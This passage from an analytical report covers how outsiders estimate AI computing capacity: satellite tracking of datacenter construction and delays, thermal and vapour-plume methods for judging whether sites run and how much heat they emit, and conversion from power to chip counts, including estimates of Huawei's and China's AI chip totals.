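A 50 MW building in Vineland, New Jersey, shows why the postponement is necessary. The developer DataOne planned to build it in four months for Nebius, a cloud company. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) reports that the shell went up very fast but the equipment took far longer. The first chillers, enough for 25 MW, went onto the roof in September 2025, when an executive was already saying that delivery of the full building was imminent. On 15 December the second batch was still not in place. Even visible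 chillers don't settle the date. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that DataOne delivered the first 25 MW around October 2025, but *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* (2026), by SynMax, a company that tracks energy and data center construction by satellite, reports that a drone with a thermal camera found all the cooling units cold on 9 March 2026. The disagreement may arise partly because delivery to a tenant and first use are different events.

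Estimates of total construction time depend on the stage from which they are measured. The Federation's study gives 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) cites 12 to 18 months for construction, a figure from the data company Sightline Climate. Epoch AI's introduction to the database gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to 1 GW of facility power. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) reviewed 138 American projects due in 2025 and found that the median build was five months shorter than before and that large projects often took no longer than small ones.

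SynMax turns such records into forecasts. SynMax's *You Knew Before the Financial Times Did* gives dates for four units at American data centers:

| Unit | Land clearing seen | First structure seen | Announced opening | SynMax's median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 Sep 2025 | 3 Mar 2026 | 30 Jun 2026 | 20 Apr 2027 |
| B | 12 Jul 2025 | 13 Nov 2025 | 30 Jun 2026 | 31 Dec 2026 |
| C | 21 Feb 2026 | 24 Mar 2026 | 31 Dec 2027 | 11 May 2027 |
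| D | 13 Mar 2026 | None by 23 Apr 2026 | 30 Jun 2026 | 12 Dec 2027 |

For A, B and C, the estimated date is exactly 413 days after the first structure appeared. SynMax describes a probability model, but here its median is the date of the first structure plus a typical building time, and later activity on site doesn't seem to have changed it. The first structure is probably a better starting point than land clearing, because the time between clearing and the first structure ranged from 31 days for C to 181 days for A.

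An outsider could do much the same for a Chinese site with free images, but the 413-day figure comes from American projects. Knuhtsen and colleagues say prefabricated construction is "old news" in China but new to American AI sites, so the typical time in China may well be shorter.

Some sites skip the usual construction stages. Meta installed AI chips in large fabric tents in 2025 and had the first tents up 56 days after land clearing. xAI powered up the first Colossus about four months after the first mobile generators arrived. It was in an existing warehouse, so an analyst waiting for foundations and a steel frame would have missed it.

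### The Ajman site

The Federation's study followed the Ajman building from cleared land to roof and compared each stage with what Khazna announced at the time. On 15 October 2024, Khazna said it had broken ground on a data center with 20 halls of 5 MW each. A Sentinel-2 image from the previous day fits the announcement. It shows the outline of the plot and a dark line inside it, which a sharper image from November showed to be the start of a road. Two fenced construction yards were already there in May.

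Khazna's claim on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete was wrong, or at least very generous. An image from eighteen days earlier showed unfinished foundations, but images taken after the claim are stronger evidence. In late May and June, pale material, probably concrete slabs, was still spreading over the dark foundation layer. On 22 August there were thin metal frames on top, but the easternmost part was still bare. If those frames are the steel structures, the announcement came at least four months early.

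Khazna postponed the opening from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026, a delay of at least 15 months. The new date is for an "initial project phase", so it may cover only part of the project. For this site, an industry average was a better guide than the builder's own schedule. Adding the usual 18 to 30 months to the groundbreaking in October 2024 gives an opening between April 2026 and April 2027, which includes the revised date. The true window is somewhat earlier, because the usual range starts with the concept and not with the groundbreaking.

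The 150-day rule does less well. The roof was well advanced on 13 November 2025, and if it had been finished that day, the rule would give an opening in April 2026, eight months before Khazna's date. Epoch AI used the Ajman building as a reference for dating the much larger Stargate site near Abu Dhabi, so a mistake about Ajman could carry over to that estimate.

### Delayed projects in the United States

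A *Financial Times* analysis published on 16 April 2026 used SynMax's data to track construction across the whole American market, and reported that almost 40% of data center projects were at risk of falling behind schedule. PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines* adds that 60% of the projects due in 2027 had not begun construction. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (2026) reports that major projects involving Microsoft, OpenAI and others would miss their dates by more than three months.

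The clearest example was a campus in Shackelford County, Texas, which Oracle is developing for OpenAI. The plan was for ten buildings and 1.4 GW, with delivery in the second half of 2026. In early April, images showed six cleared plots, with signs of construction on only one. SynMax thought one building might be ready by the end of the year but considered 2027 more realistic. At a 1.2 GW site in Milam County, also in Texas, only one building was under construction.

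OpenAI, Oracle, Nebius and the developer SB Energy told the newspaper that their projects were on schedule, but construction executives described shortages of electricians and pipe fitters. In a mid-2026 survey, Thomas reported five buildings under construction at the Shackelford campus, so work had sped up considerably since April. The campus still had no visible power equipment, and Thomas expected most of its power in 2027 or later. This supports SynMax's estimate of the opening date, although "on schedule" may refer to a schedule that the companies have since changed.

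The reported share of delayed projects is weaker evidence than the individual sites, because it depends on which promised dates are counted. SynMax's *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* measures progress against the dates that companies gave investors or that SynMax's partner IIR Energy, an industry research group, has on file. By that measure, several projects were ahead of public expectations for the next few quarters, while about 4.5 GW had slipped to late 2027. The total for 2026 is also uncertain. Sightline Climate expected about 12 GW of new American capacity, while SynMax's *Paper GWs vs. Real Progress* gave a target of 22.6 GW in January. In its April construction review, SynMax counted nearly 600 projects, with more than 30 GW, that had at some point claimed a 2026 opening. It thought about 200 of them, with 10 GW, were likely to open that year. Two-thirds of the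 projects would then be late or never built, a much higher share than the newspaper's 40%.

Knuhtsen and colleagues object to a related claim, based on Sightline's data, that half of the capacity due in 2026 would face delay or cancellation. They argue that many of the missing projects were never serious. One developer announced a 5 GW campus with 300 MW due in 2026, but satellite images show no work at the site. Over six months, their forecast for the end of 2026 changed by only about 1% for the data centers that the largest cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for those that others build and lease out. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells a rival to SynMax's product, so both sides have a commercial interest in the dispute.

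Both approaches treat physical work at a site as much better evidence than an announcement. SynMax says that developers have canceled only one project, a 150 MW solar farm, out of the 136 GW of projects whose land it has seen cleared. That total includes power plants as well as data centers, and many of the projects are too recent to have had much time to fail. Projects can also stall after construction begins, as when Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater data center in Wisconsin in January 2025.

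## Heat, vapour and other signs that a site is running

A data center can have its roof, substation and all its chillers in place and still be switched off. At the DataOne building in New Jersey, thermal images taken by a drone showed every cooling unit cold about six months after the first ones arrived. An outsider who has estimated a site's capacity therefore still has to determine whether the site is running and how much heat it gives off.

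The heat leaving a site would be more valuable to know, but it is much harder to measure. Nearly all the electricity a site uses turns into heat, so measuring that heat would show how many megawatts the site was using at that hour, regardless of its equipment's capacity. Much of the published research comes from Savannah River National Laboratory, a US government laboratory in South Carolina that studied cooling towers to monitor suspected weapons sites.

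### Vapor, fans, cars and warm transformers

The most visible sign of operation is a white plume above a cooling tower. The air leaving the tower is warm and close to saturated with water vapor. As it mixes with the outside air, it cools and can hold less vapor, and any excess condenses into droplets 2 to 3 thousandths of a millimeter wide (Sobecki, Garrett and colleagues, 2023, *Assessment of Mechanical Draft Cooling Tower Thermal Emissions from Visual Images of Plumes*). The plume ends where enough dry air has mixed in to evaporate the droplets.

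Whether a plume forms depends heavily on the weather. If a cooling tower blows out saturated air at 20 °C on a 0 °C day with 80% humidity, mixing it with an equal amount of outside air gives air at 10 °C with 8.9 grams of water per kilogram. Air at that temperature can hold only 7.6 grams, so the rest becomes fog. On a 20 °C day with 50% humidity, the same tower might blow out saturated air at 30 °C. An equal mixture would then be at 25 °C and contain 17.2 grams of water per kilogram, below the 20.1 grams it can hold, so no fog would form. The tower could be removing a similar amount of heat on both days.

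A visible plume is strong evidence that a cooling tower is running, but the absence of one is weak evidence that it is off, except in cold, damp weather. Humidity usually falls during the morning, and many optical satellites pass at around half past ten, when some plumes will already have disappeared. Air-cooled chillers and dry coils evaporate no water, so they produce no plume.

A large plume would cover many pixels of a free image with 10 m pixels, which is far too coarse to show a fan. Sobecki and colleagues measured plumes at one power plant with volumes of 1,274 to 2,247,000 cubic meters, equal to cubes between 11 and 131 m on a side.

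Moving fans leave a subtler trace, colored ghosts in satellite images. Many imaging satellites record red, green and blue light with separate rows of detectors, which pass over the same spot a fraction of a second apart. Software aligns the three pictures so that stationary objects coincide, but a fan blade moves between pictures and so appears in different places in the red and the blue. If a fan turns twice a second and two of the pictures are a tenth of a second apart, the blade turns 72 degrees between them. Epoch AI cites such artifacts as evidence that one of the Horinger buildings is operating.

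This should work better for cooling towers than for chillers. In an image sold as 30 cm resolution, the color pixels are usually about 1.2 m wide, and the finer detail comes from a separate black-and-white image. A tower fan 5.5 m wide spans four or five color pixels, while a chiller fan about a meter wide is narrower than one.

A turning fan also doesn't prove that any computers are on. Epoch AI's *Meta Huntsville* notes color artifacts on a small number of fans at a Meta site in Alabama but lists the site's IT power as 0 MW. Engineers may have been testing the cooling, and wind can also turn an idle fan. Some fans can also be off while a site is running, because operators control the water temperature partly by switching fans off. Sobecki and colleagues illustrate two moments when only eight and seven of the plant's twelve fans were on.

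Parked cars are a weak sign that a site is running, because construction crews are much larger than the staff of a finished data center. A full parking lot probably means workers are still fitting out the building. If the lot empties, the site may have opened, or construction may have stopped.

Warm equipment shows up in thermal imagery. A large transformer turns about half a percent of the power that passes through it into heat, so a 150 MW substation gives off about 750 kW, enough to warm the transformer's casing. The transformer produces some of this heat whenever it is connected to the grid, even if nothing is drawing power from it, so a slightly warm transformer may show only that the utility has switched it on.

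Warm roofs are hard to interpret in daytime because the sun heats them too. Sunlight can deliver about 1 kW per square meter, or about 100 MW across the Ajman building's 100,000 square meters, which is as much power as Khazna planned for all 20 of the building's halls. A white roof reflects most of the sunlight, but the rest can easily hide any warmth from inside. Night images avoid this problem, although a well-insulated roof may be no warmer than nearby roofs at any hour.

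### From temperature to megawatts

A thermal image gives a surface's temperature, inferred from its infrared radiation. Converting that into megawatts of heat is difficult because very little of the heat leaves as radiation. For example, a cooling tower whose top is 10 m square and 20 °C warmer than its surroundings loses about 12 kW by radiation. By the rule that Barth and colleagues fitted to cooling towers (130.5 kW per square meter of floor area), this tower can remove about 13 MW. Radiation is about a thousandth of that total, and the rest leaves in moving air and evaporated water.

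Sobecki and colleagues calculate that larger part with an equation that can be written as

heat = air flow × [c × (T_out − T_in) + L × (q_out − q_in)]

The air flow is in kilograms per second. T_in and T_out are the temperatures of the air before and after it passes through the tower, and q_in and q_out are the kilograms of water vapor in each kilogram of that air. The constant c is the energy needed to warm a kilogram of air by one degree (about 1 kilojoule), and L is the energy needed to evaporate a kilogram of water (about 2,430 kilojoules).

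The tower in their study has twelve cells, or fan compartments, each with an opening 10 m wide. Air leaves at about 6 m per second, so each cell emits roughly 540 kg of air per second. If the outside air is at 20 °C with 50% humidity and the exhaust is saturated at 30 °C, each kilogram of air carries off 10 kilojoules as warmth and 47 as vapour. Each cell then removes about 31 MW, and the whole tower about 370 MW. The tower's average in the study was 378 MW.

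The example also shows how sensitive the result is to errors in the inputs. If the analyst reads the exhaust temperature as 31 °C instead of 30, the estimate rises by about 9%. If the outside humidity was 80%, the true figure is almost a fifth lower. The estimate is proportional to the air flow, so an analyst who assumes that a fan is at full speed when it is at half speed doubles the estimate. Satellite images do not show the humidity or the speed of the air.

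A cooling tower with warmer exhaust can be removing less heat than one with cooler exhaust. *Operational Cooling Tower Model (CTTool v1.0)* (Aleman and Garrett, 2015) reports measurements from one cooling tower cell at the Savannah River Site, a US nuclear weapons complex. With the fan on, the water cooled by 3.55 °C on average as it passed through, and the air left 1.2 °C cooler than it entered. With the fan off, the water cooled by only 1.31 °C, but the air left 7.3 °C warmer. If the water flow was the same in both cases, the cell removed less than half as much heat with the fan off. The two sets of measurements cover different periods, and the weather accounts for some of the contrast. But a fan also moves so much air that each kilogram has to carry little heat, and evaporation can cool that air below the outside temperature.

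### Pixels wider than the tower

This assumes that the camera can pick out the tower. When a pixel covers more ground than the tower does, its recorded temperature is close to the average of everything in it. A tower 10 m wide fills 1% of a pixel 100 m wide, which is the resolution of the thermal cameras on the American Landsat satellites. If the tower is 20 °C warmer than its surroundings, it raises the pixel's temperature by 0.2 °C.

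| Width of a pixel | Share of the pixel that the tower fills | Rise in the pixel's temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 m | All of it, near the tower's center | 20 °C |
| 20 m | 25% | 5 °C |
| 100 m | 1% | 0.2 °C |
| 500 m | 0.04% | 0.008 °C |

One cooling tower would warm a 100 m pixel by 0.2 °C, which nobody would notice because roofs, asphalt and bare soil commonly differ from one another by several degrees. A whole site is easier to detect, since 20 such towers in a single pixel would raise its temperature by 4 °C. Even then, the analyst could not separate the towers from a warm roof beside them.

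Thermal images with 3.5 m pixels show a cooling tower distinctly. An air-cooled chiller about as wide as a shipping container (2.4 m) is narrower than a pixel, so its temperature blends with that of the gap next to it.

### The Savannah River model

Garrett's *Monitoring Waste Heat Rejection to the Environment via Remote Sensing* describes a US Department of Energy project that began in about 2000 to test what a sharper thermal satellite could reveal about power plants. The satellite, the Multi-spectral Thermal Imager, had thermal pixels 20 m wide. With the operators' permission, scientists from Savannah River measured water and air temperatures on the ground at five American nuclear plants to calibrate the images. Over about two years, the satellite took 10 to 33 good clear-sky images of each plant.

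One of the five plants, Vogtle in Georgia, has very large cooling towers that work without fans. *Plant Vogtle cooling tower studies* (2000) reports six field studies there with cameras on the ground. While one reactor was shutting down, infrared images showed the plume's maximum temperature falling along with the power. This is encouraging for tracking a single site over time, because the tower's shape and materials stay the same from one image to the next. The calculations were less accurate in gusty wind and for small plumes, giving temperatures several degrees below the measured ones.

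Factories usually have smaller towers with fans. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes imagery for the US government, sponsored a model of these because suspected weapons programs use them. The result was CTTool, the program that Aleman and Garrett document. It works backward from the temperature in the image:

1. The analyst enters the tower's dimensions, the weather at the time of the image, the flow of water and air, and the angle from which the satellite viewed the tower.
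2. The program guesses the temperature of the hot water entering the tower.
3. It divides the inside of the tower into thin layers and calculates, for each, how much heat and vapor passes from the falling water to the air. This gives the temperatures of the water and air that leave.
4. It compares the calculated exhaust temperature with the one in the image, then raises or lowers its guess until the two match.
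5. From the matching solution, it computes the heat that the tower is giving off.

The last step is simple if the water flow is known:

heat = water flow × heat capacity of water × drop in water temperature

At the power plant that Sobecki and colleagues studied, 13.9 cubic meters of water pass through the cooling tower each second, so the tower removes about 58 MW of heat for each degree Celsius that the water cools. The water normally cools by 6 to 11 °C, so the tower removes 350 to 640 MW.

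Outside analysts can measure the tower's dimensions from photographs, but they have to assume most of the other inputs. If the water flow is unknown, CTTool can estimate it from the area of the tower's top, but the analyst has to supply the air flow with the fans on. Weather data normally has to come from the nearest station, which may be many kilometers away.

The exhaust temperature is hard to read from the image because the apparent temperature depends on the tower's materials and internal geometry, and the radiation has to pass through the tower's own plume of vapor to reach the camera. *Radiometric modeling of mechanical draft cooling towers* (Montanaro, 2009) simulates these effects to derive a correction, and CTTool uses the results, which cover 32,400 combinations of conditions. The camera usually can't isolate the opening where the air comes out, so the program also estimates the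 temperatures of the fan's housing and the roof around it and averages them by visible area. If the satellite's view is tilted more than about 45 degrees, the housing hides the opening entirely and the estimate becomes much less certain.

Aleman and Garrett compared the model with thermometer readings from the towers at Savannah River. The last column of this table is the average error divided by the average measured temperature drop, which is also roughly the error in the estimated heat when the water flow is known.

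| Tower cell | Fan | Measured drop in water temperature | Average error of the model | Error as a share of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-Area | On | 3.18 °C | 0.60 °C | 19% |
| F-Area | Off | 0.81 °C | 0.53 °C | 65% |
| H-Area | On | 3.55 °C | 0.77 °C | 22% |
| H-Area | Off | 1.31 °C | 0.69 °C | 53% |

These are errors for single readings, and the averages were closer. For the F-Area cell with its fan on, the model's average drop was 3.17 °C and the measured average was 3.18 °C. But the comparison leaves out the errors a satellite image would add, and the weather and water data came from instruments on site. The laboratory had also used these measurements while developing the model. The errors would surely be larger at a foreign site.

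Towers are hardest to model with the fans off, and these cases were the reason for much of the work. Towers at suspected weapons sites often run that way for long periods, with warm water still circulating. An analyst can assume the fan's designed air flow when it is on, but when it is off, only warmth and wind move air through the tower, so the model has to calculate the flow as well. In one common type of tower, wind increases the flow on one side and can stop it on the other. The tower also gives off little heat with the fans off, so the same error in degrees causes a larger percentage error in the heat estimate.

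This could matter for data centers in cold places such as Inner Mongolia, where operators may need few fans in winter. CTTool also covers only towers that evaporate water. The physics is simpler for air-cooled chillers because the equation has no vapor term, but the analyst would still need the air flow and the air temperature above fans a meter wide.

### Heat from the size of a plume

In a 2023 study in *Atmosphere*, Sobecki and colleagues at the same laboratory tried to estimate the heat without a thermal camera. They used the plume's volume in ordinary photographs, since more heat produces a bigger plume in the same weather.

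Researchers placed eight cameras on the ground around the twelve-cell tower of a gas-fired power plant in the southeastern United States. A neural network outlined the plume in each picture. The software then started with a block of space above the tower and removed every part that any camera showed to be clear, which left an estimate of the plume's shape and volume. The team collected 289 volumes. For each one, they simulated a rising plume at higher and higher exhaust temperatures until it was as large as the real one, and took the heat output from that run. The true heat output came from the plant's own records.

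The method estimated the mean well, with an error of 6% to 12% depending on the weather data used. With data averaged from 11 airports, the estimated mean was 343 MW and the true mean was 378 MW. It was much less accurate for single plumes, with a typical error of 103 MW, or 27% of the mean, and a correlation of only 0.60 between estimated and true values. *Multi-Modal Machine Learning to Predict the Energy Discharge Levels* (Sobecki, Deschaine and d'Entremont, 2024), a follow-up on the same 289 cases, reports a worst single error of 118%.

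The weather was the main source of error. An error of 1 °C in the gap between the air temperature and the dew point (the temperature at which vapor starts to condense) changed the average estimate by 17%. The estimate also depended on the choice of airports, averaging 2% below the true value for the six urban or military ones and 21% below for the five rural ones. The team couldn't explain the difference and chose the first group as the best data. Someone without the plant's records could not have known which group was more accurate, so 6% is probably too optimistic for a site that does not cooperate.

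Averaging over more images reduces random errors. An average over 50 plumes had an error of about 4.5%, if the weather data had no overall bias. Averaging over weeks or months would suit a data center, because the analyst mostly wants to know typical use. But collecting 50 usable plumes from orbit could take a long time, judging by the 10 to 33 clear images the Energy Department's satellite gathered in two years.

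The 2024 study also trained neural networks to predict the heat from the weather, the plant's operating data and the plume. The networks explained more than 95% of the variation in cases not used in training, compared with 36% for the simulation. Training them required the tower's true power output, which an uncooperative operator withholds. The team did not test the networks on any other tower.

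An outsider also cannot put eight cameras around a foreign data center. According to the Vogtle studies, estimating a plume's volume from a satellite would take a large, stable plume, two images from different angles and the plume's shadow on the ground. In those studies, volumes estimated from three camera angles were typically 20% to 30% larger than the simulated ones, and one was twice as large. Data center plumes would be harder to measure than those of power plants, because small plumes gave the worst results and a building like those at Google's Omaha site gives off about 100 MW of heat or less.

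### Data centers in thermal images

On 16 December 2025, SatVu (2025) released a thermal image of a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, at a resolution of 3.5 m. The company said that heat from the chillers, transformers and electrical yards showed which parts of the site were active. SatVu's first satellite, HotSat-1, failed in December 2023, and *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, an article on Space.com, concluded that the image probably dated from that year. SatVu didn't name the mine, but the article notes that Riot Platforms has one in Rockdale that uses 700 MW.

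SatVu's thermal image of a bitcoin mine supports the claim that thermal imagery can distinguish working equipment from idle equipment within a site. The mine is a reasonable stand-in for an AI data center because both are buildings full of chips under heavy load. SatVu did not estimate the heat in megawatts.

In Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*, a SatVu vice president said, plausibly, that infrared images with 3.5 m resolution can show when a data center turns on its air conditioning or when a substation starts to give off heat. Each image covers 16 square kilometers, enough for a whole campus. Clouds block the infrared radiation that SatVu's cameras record, although the company's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) promises oversight around the clock "regardless of weather".

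HotSat-2, the replacement, went into orbit in March 2026. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) presented the satellite's first images on 7 May, and none was of a data center. The best of them showed that a refinery in Santiago de Cuba was running on 25 April, two days before the Cuban government announced the restart and before any other public source reported it. SatVu also described a gas plant in Australia as "running at 50% operational capacity" and the world's largest oil refinery, in India, as running below full capacity. It did not explain how it reached either judgment, so outsiders can't tell whether 50% is a measurement or a count of the units that looked warm.

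HotSat-2 began commercial service at the end of June, according to SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026). Hydrosat is also planning high-resolution thermal satellites for governments that want their own, as Faleti (2026) reports in *Hydrosat Advances Sovereign Thermal Imaging Offering with Complementary Nyktòs and Osiris Programs*. More satellites would provide more frequent images, which would help establish when a site opened and whether it has run steadily since.

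*The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Lio' and colleagues, March 2026) combined satellite records of land temperature from 2004 to 2024, on a 500 m grid, with a database of more than 11,000 data centers. It left out sites in dense cities and compared the temperature around each remaining site when it opened with the average of earlier years. The land was about 2 °C warmer on average, with a range from 0.3 to 9.1 °C. The average increase was 1 °C as far as 4.5 km away.

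The warming near a site is probably a poor guide to its power, because most of it seems to come from something other than the site's heat. Land that is 1 °C warmer radiates about 5 watts more per square meter. Keeping a circle with a radius of 4.5 km (64 square kilometers) that warm would therefore take more than 300 MW for the radiation alone, and wind would carry off more heat. Most data centers are far smaller than that, and the Chinese ones in SemiAnalysis's count average about 24 MW. Cooling equipment also sends most of its heat up into the air, not into the soil. More likely causes of the warming are the roofs, asphalt and bare ground that replace vegetation, other construction in the area, and general warming over the period. The study did not estimate the power of any site.

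No published work seems to have compared a thermal estimate of a data center's power with its metered load. The closest work consists of studies of power plants whose operators shared their records, and images of data centers that distinguish warm equipment from cold. Thermal imagery can help show that a data center is on and which parts are working, but until someone makes that comparison, any estimate in megawatts based on it has an unknown error.

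The comparison should be feasible in a country where operators or utilities will share meter readings. A bitcoin mine in Texas would be a good place to start, because miners there often shut down machines when electricity is expensive. A satellite could record the same equipment at several known loads, much as the cameras at Vogtle recorded the plume while the reactor shut down.

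## Chip production, trade data and the step from power to chips

Once an analyst has an estimate of a site's IT power, one division turns it into a number of chips. Epoch AI uses this formula:

chip count = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is the most power that one AI chip can draw for long periods, which manufacturers publish. The **server overhead** covers everything else in the chip's server, such as ordinary processors, memory and network cards. The **IT overhead** covers the computing equipment outside those servers, and Epoch AI sets it at 1.14 for all chips. Epoch AI calculates the server overhead for Nvidia's chips from data sheets. For other companies' chips, it uses a combined factor of 1.74 for both overheads, taken from one of Nvidia's racks, but Huawei's servers may well have different overheads.

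A site with 100 MW of IT power could hold about 57,000 Nvidia B200 chips. Each chip draws 1,000 W, so with the factor of 1.74 it needs 1,740 W of the site's IT power. At about 2.5 H100e per chip, the site would have about 144,000 H100e. With the mix of Huawei chips at Horinger, where Epoch AI estimates 81,000 H100e on 170 MW, the same 100 MW would provide about 48,000 H100e, a third as much.

A site could get less computing power per watt than that. The H20 is a weakened chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. It draws 400 W and is equivalent to about 0.15 H100s, going by the sales figures that ChinaTalk quotes.

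| Chips in a 100 MW site | H100e per chip | Number of chips | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | 2.5 | 57,000 | 144,000 |
| Huawei 910B and 910C, at Horinger's ratio | 0.34 and 0.76 | At least 63,000 | 48,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 144,000 | 21,000 |

An analyst who got a hall's power exactly right but mistook its H20s for B200s would overestimate its computing capacity almost sevenfold. The H20 row probably overstates the chip's computing capacity per watt slightly, because the other parts of a server use a larger share of the power when the AI chips draw so little. However, the H20 has unusually fast memory, which H100e does not measure, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at running trained models.

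Newer chips do not always provide more computing per megawatt. Epoch AI expects a building at Horinger, due to open in 2028 with Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips, to add 135 MW and 37,000 H100e, or about 27,000 H100e per 100 MW.

The figure for B200s is somewhat high for real sites. The version of the chip in Nvidia's large racks can draw up to 1,200 W, which lowers the result to about 120,000 H100e per 100 MW. Epoch AI's estimates work out to 118,000 for Colossus 2 and 124,000 for the Stargate campus in Abilene.

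Analysts can easily be wrong by exactly a factor of two at this step, in several ways. Nvidia's data sheets normally give speeds "with sparsity", which assume that the chip can skip half the calculations, so Epoch AI halves them. Nvidia's GB200 contains two B200 chips, and a rack called the GB200 NVL72 contains 72 B200s, not 72 GB200s. Epoch AI has found that industry sources who report "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 B200s. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has spoken of 6 million processors from Blackwell, the B200's generation, when he was counting the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately.

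### Inferring the chip type

When the type of chip in a data center is hidden, Epoch AI infers it from the owner's purchases, using a separate dataset of who bought which chips. To build this dataset, Epoch AI starts from the number of each Nvidia model sold per quarter and divides the sales among buyers. Nvidia regularly discloses that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data center revenue, and financial analysts publish estimates of each customer's share.

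Researchers can check estimates of a company's chip purchases against its total investment. Analysts put Meta's share of Nvidia's data center revenue at about 11% in 2024. If the share had stayed there, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's investment in 2025, which is implausible for a company rapidly expanding its AI capacity. Epoch AI therefore raised its estimate for 2025 to about 13%.

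Allowing one quarter between sale and use, Epoch AI expects a Microsoft site that opened in the second quarter of 2025 to hold B200s, and a Google site that opened in early 2026 to hold a mix of two generations of Google's own chips. This reasoning could be circular, because some of the ownership figures come from data center estimates. The figure for xAI, for example, is Epoch AI's estimate of the chips in xAI's data centers. Epoch AI says it uses only the independent parts of the dataset to infer chip types.

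For Chinese sites the method is much weaker. Epoch AI assigns all of Huawei's Ascend chips to Chinese customers without breaking them down by company. It estimates Nvidia's legal sales to China from the revenue of the models made for that market, and leaves smuggled chips out of the ownership data. The chips are easy to identify at Huawei's own campuses. But at a site like the one in Ulanqab where ByteDance may be the tenant, the racks could contain H20s, Ascends, chips from a smaller Chinese designer or smuggled B200s, and these span the whole range in the table above.

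A hall's opening date somewhat narrows down which chips it is likely to hold. Chinese companies could legally buy the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, until October 2023, and the H20 from February 2024 to April 2025. Most of the Ascends Huawei sold in 2024 were 910Bs, and most of those it sold in 2025 were 910Cs, which are more than twice as powerful. A hall that opened in mid-2024 is therefore more likely to hold H20s or 910Bs than 910Cs.

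### How many chips Huawei has made

Estimators can also work out how many chips a country has in total. For China, Huawei's chips make up the largest part of that total, and analysts disagree widely about how many it produces. Epoch AI compares several figures for 2025. The US Commerce Department said 200,000 Ascend chips, the brokerage Bernstein estimated 700,000, and SemiAnalysis estimated about 805,000. Bloomberg reported about 300,000 of the 910C model alone. Epoch AI settled on about 800,000, mainly because SemiAnalysis published far more detail than the others. Epoch AI suspects that the Commerce Department counted only chips made entirely within China.

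*China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, also considers 800,000 chips for 2025, but as a deliberately aggressive scenario, double the highest public estimates he cites. His median assumption is 400,000. The choice of analyst can therefore change the estimated national total by hundreds of thousands of chips.

Using the higher figures, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* puts Huawei's total to March 2026 at 907,000 Ascend 910Cs and 600,000 Ascend 910Bs, or about 900,000 H100e combined. The database counts chips that are ready to install, so some may not be running in a data center yet.

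**Foundry output** is one check on such totals. A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, cutting each silicon wafer into pieces called dies. The 910B needs one computing die and the 910C needs two, so Epoch AI's totals require about 2.4 million dies. SemiAnalysis reports that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million from TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, in violation of export controls. In principle, every 910B and 910C sold by March 2026 could contain dies from TSMC, a possibility McGuire also raises. Estimates of what SMIC, China's leading foundry, can produce would then matter little for the stock so far, though they matter more for newer chips.

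Memory supply was probably the tighter limit. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that sit beside the computing dies. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks, enough for 1 to 2 million Ascend chips, before US controls took effect in December 2024.

Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, or 880,000 H100e. The full version of their analysis, published by Epoch AI, adds up the chips that each source of memory can support:

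- 750,000 of the Ascend 950PR, which uses a slower and more plentiful kind of memory;
- 430,000 of the 910C, with what remains of the foreign stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025;
- 240,000 of the 950DT, with Chinese HBM;
- 80,000 of the 950DT, with smuggled HBM.

The Chinese HBM figure starts from the number of wafers that the memory maker CXMT devotes to HBM each month. SemiAnalysis expects that number to rise from 5,000 to 30,000 during 2026. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of the output and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip.

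Epoch AI's total agrees with a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends this year. But half of Epoch AI's total is the 950PR, and its count for that chip is Huawei's own production target, which Tom's Hardware also reports. Both figures therefore rely at least partly on Huawei's plans.

**Company revenue** works better, because listed companies have to publish it. Dividing a company's revenue from a chip by the chip's average price gives an estimate of how many it sold. Estimates for Nvidia can be checked against CEO Jensen Huang's statement that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwells outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's revenue model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million, about 8% above and 15% below his figures.

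The annual report of Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer listed in Shanghai, can be used to estimate its AI chip sales. Cambricon sold 117,436 units in 2025, but some were small chips for devices outside data centers, which brought in only 3.39 million yuan. Epoch AI used the previous year's figures to estimate that these small chips sold for about 471 yuan each. That implies sales of about 7,200 small chips and about 110,000 AI chips. At 0.26 H100e each, the AI chips add less than 30,000 H100e, or about 3% of Huawei's total.

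### Two estimates of China's total

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, published two estimates of all the AI computing that China has, and both came to about 2.8 million H100e. Zakaria's estimate counts supply:

| Where the chips come from | H100e | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
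| Chinese chip designers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The interval for the total runs roughly from the sum of the four lower ends to the sum of the four upper ends. If the four errors are independent, that interval is too wide, because they are unlikely to all be at their extremes together.

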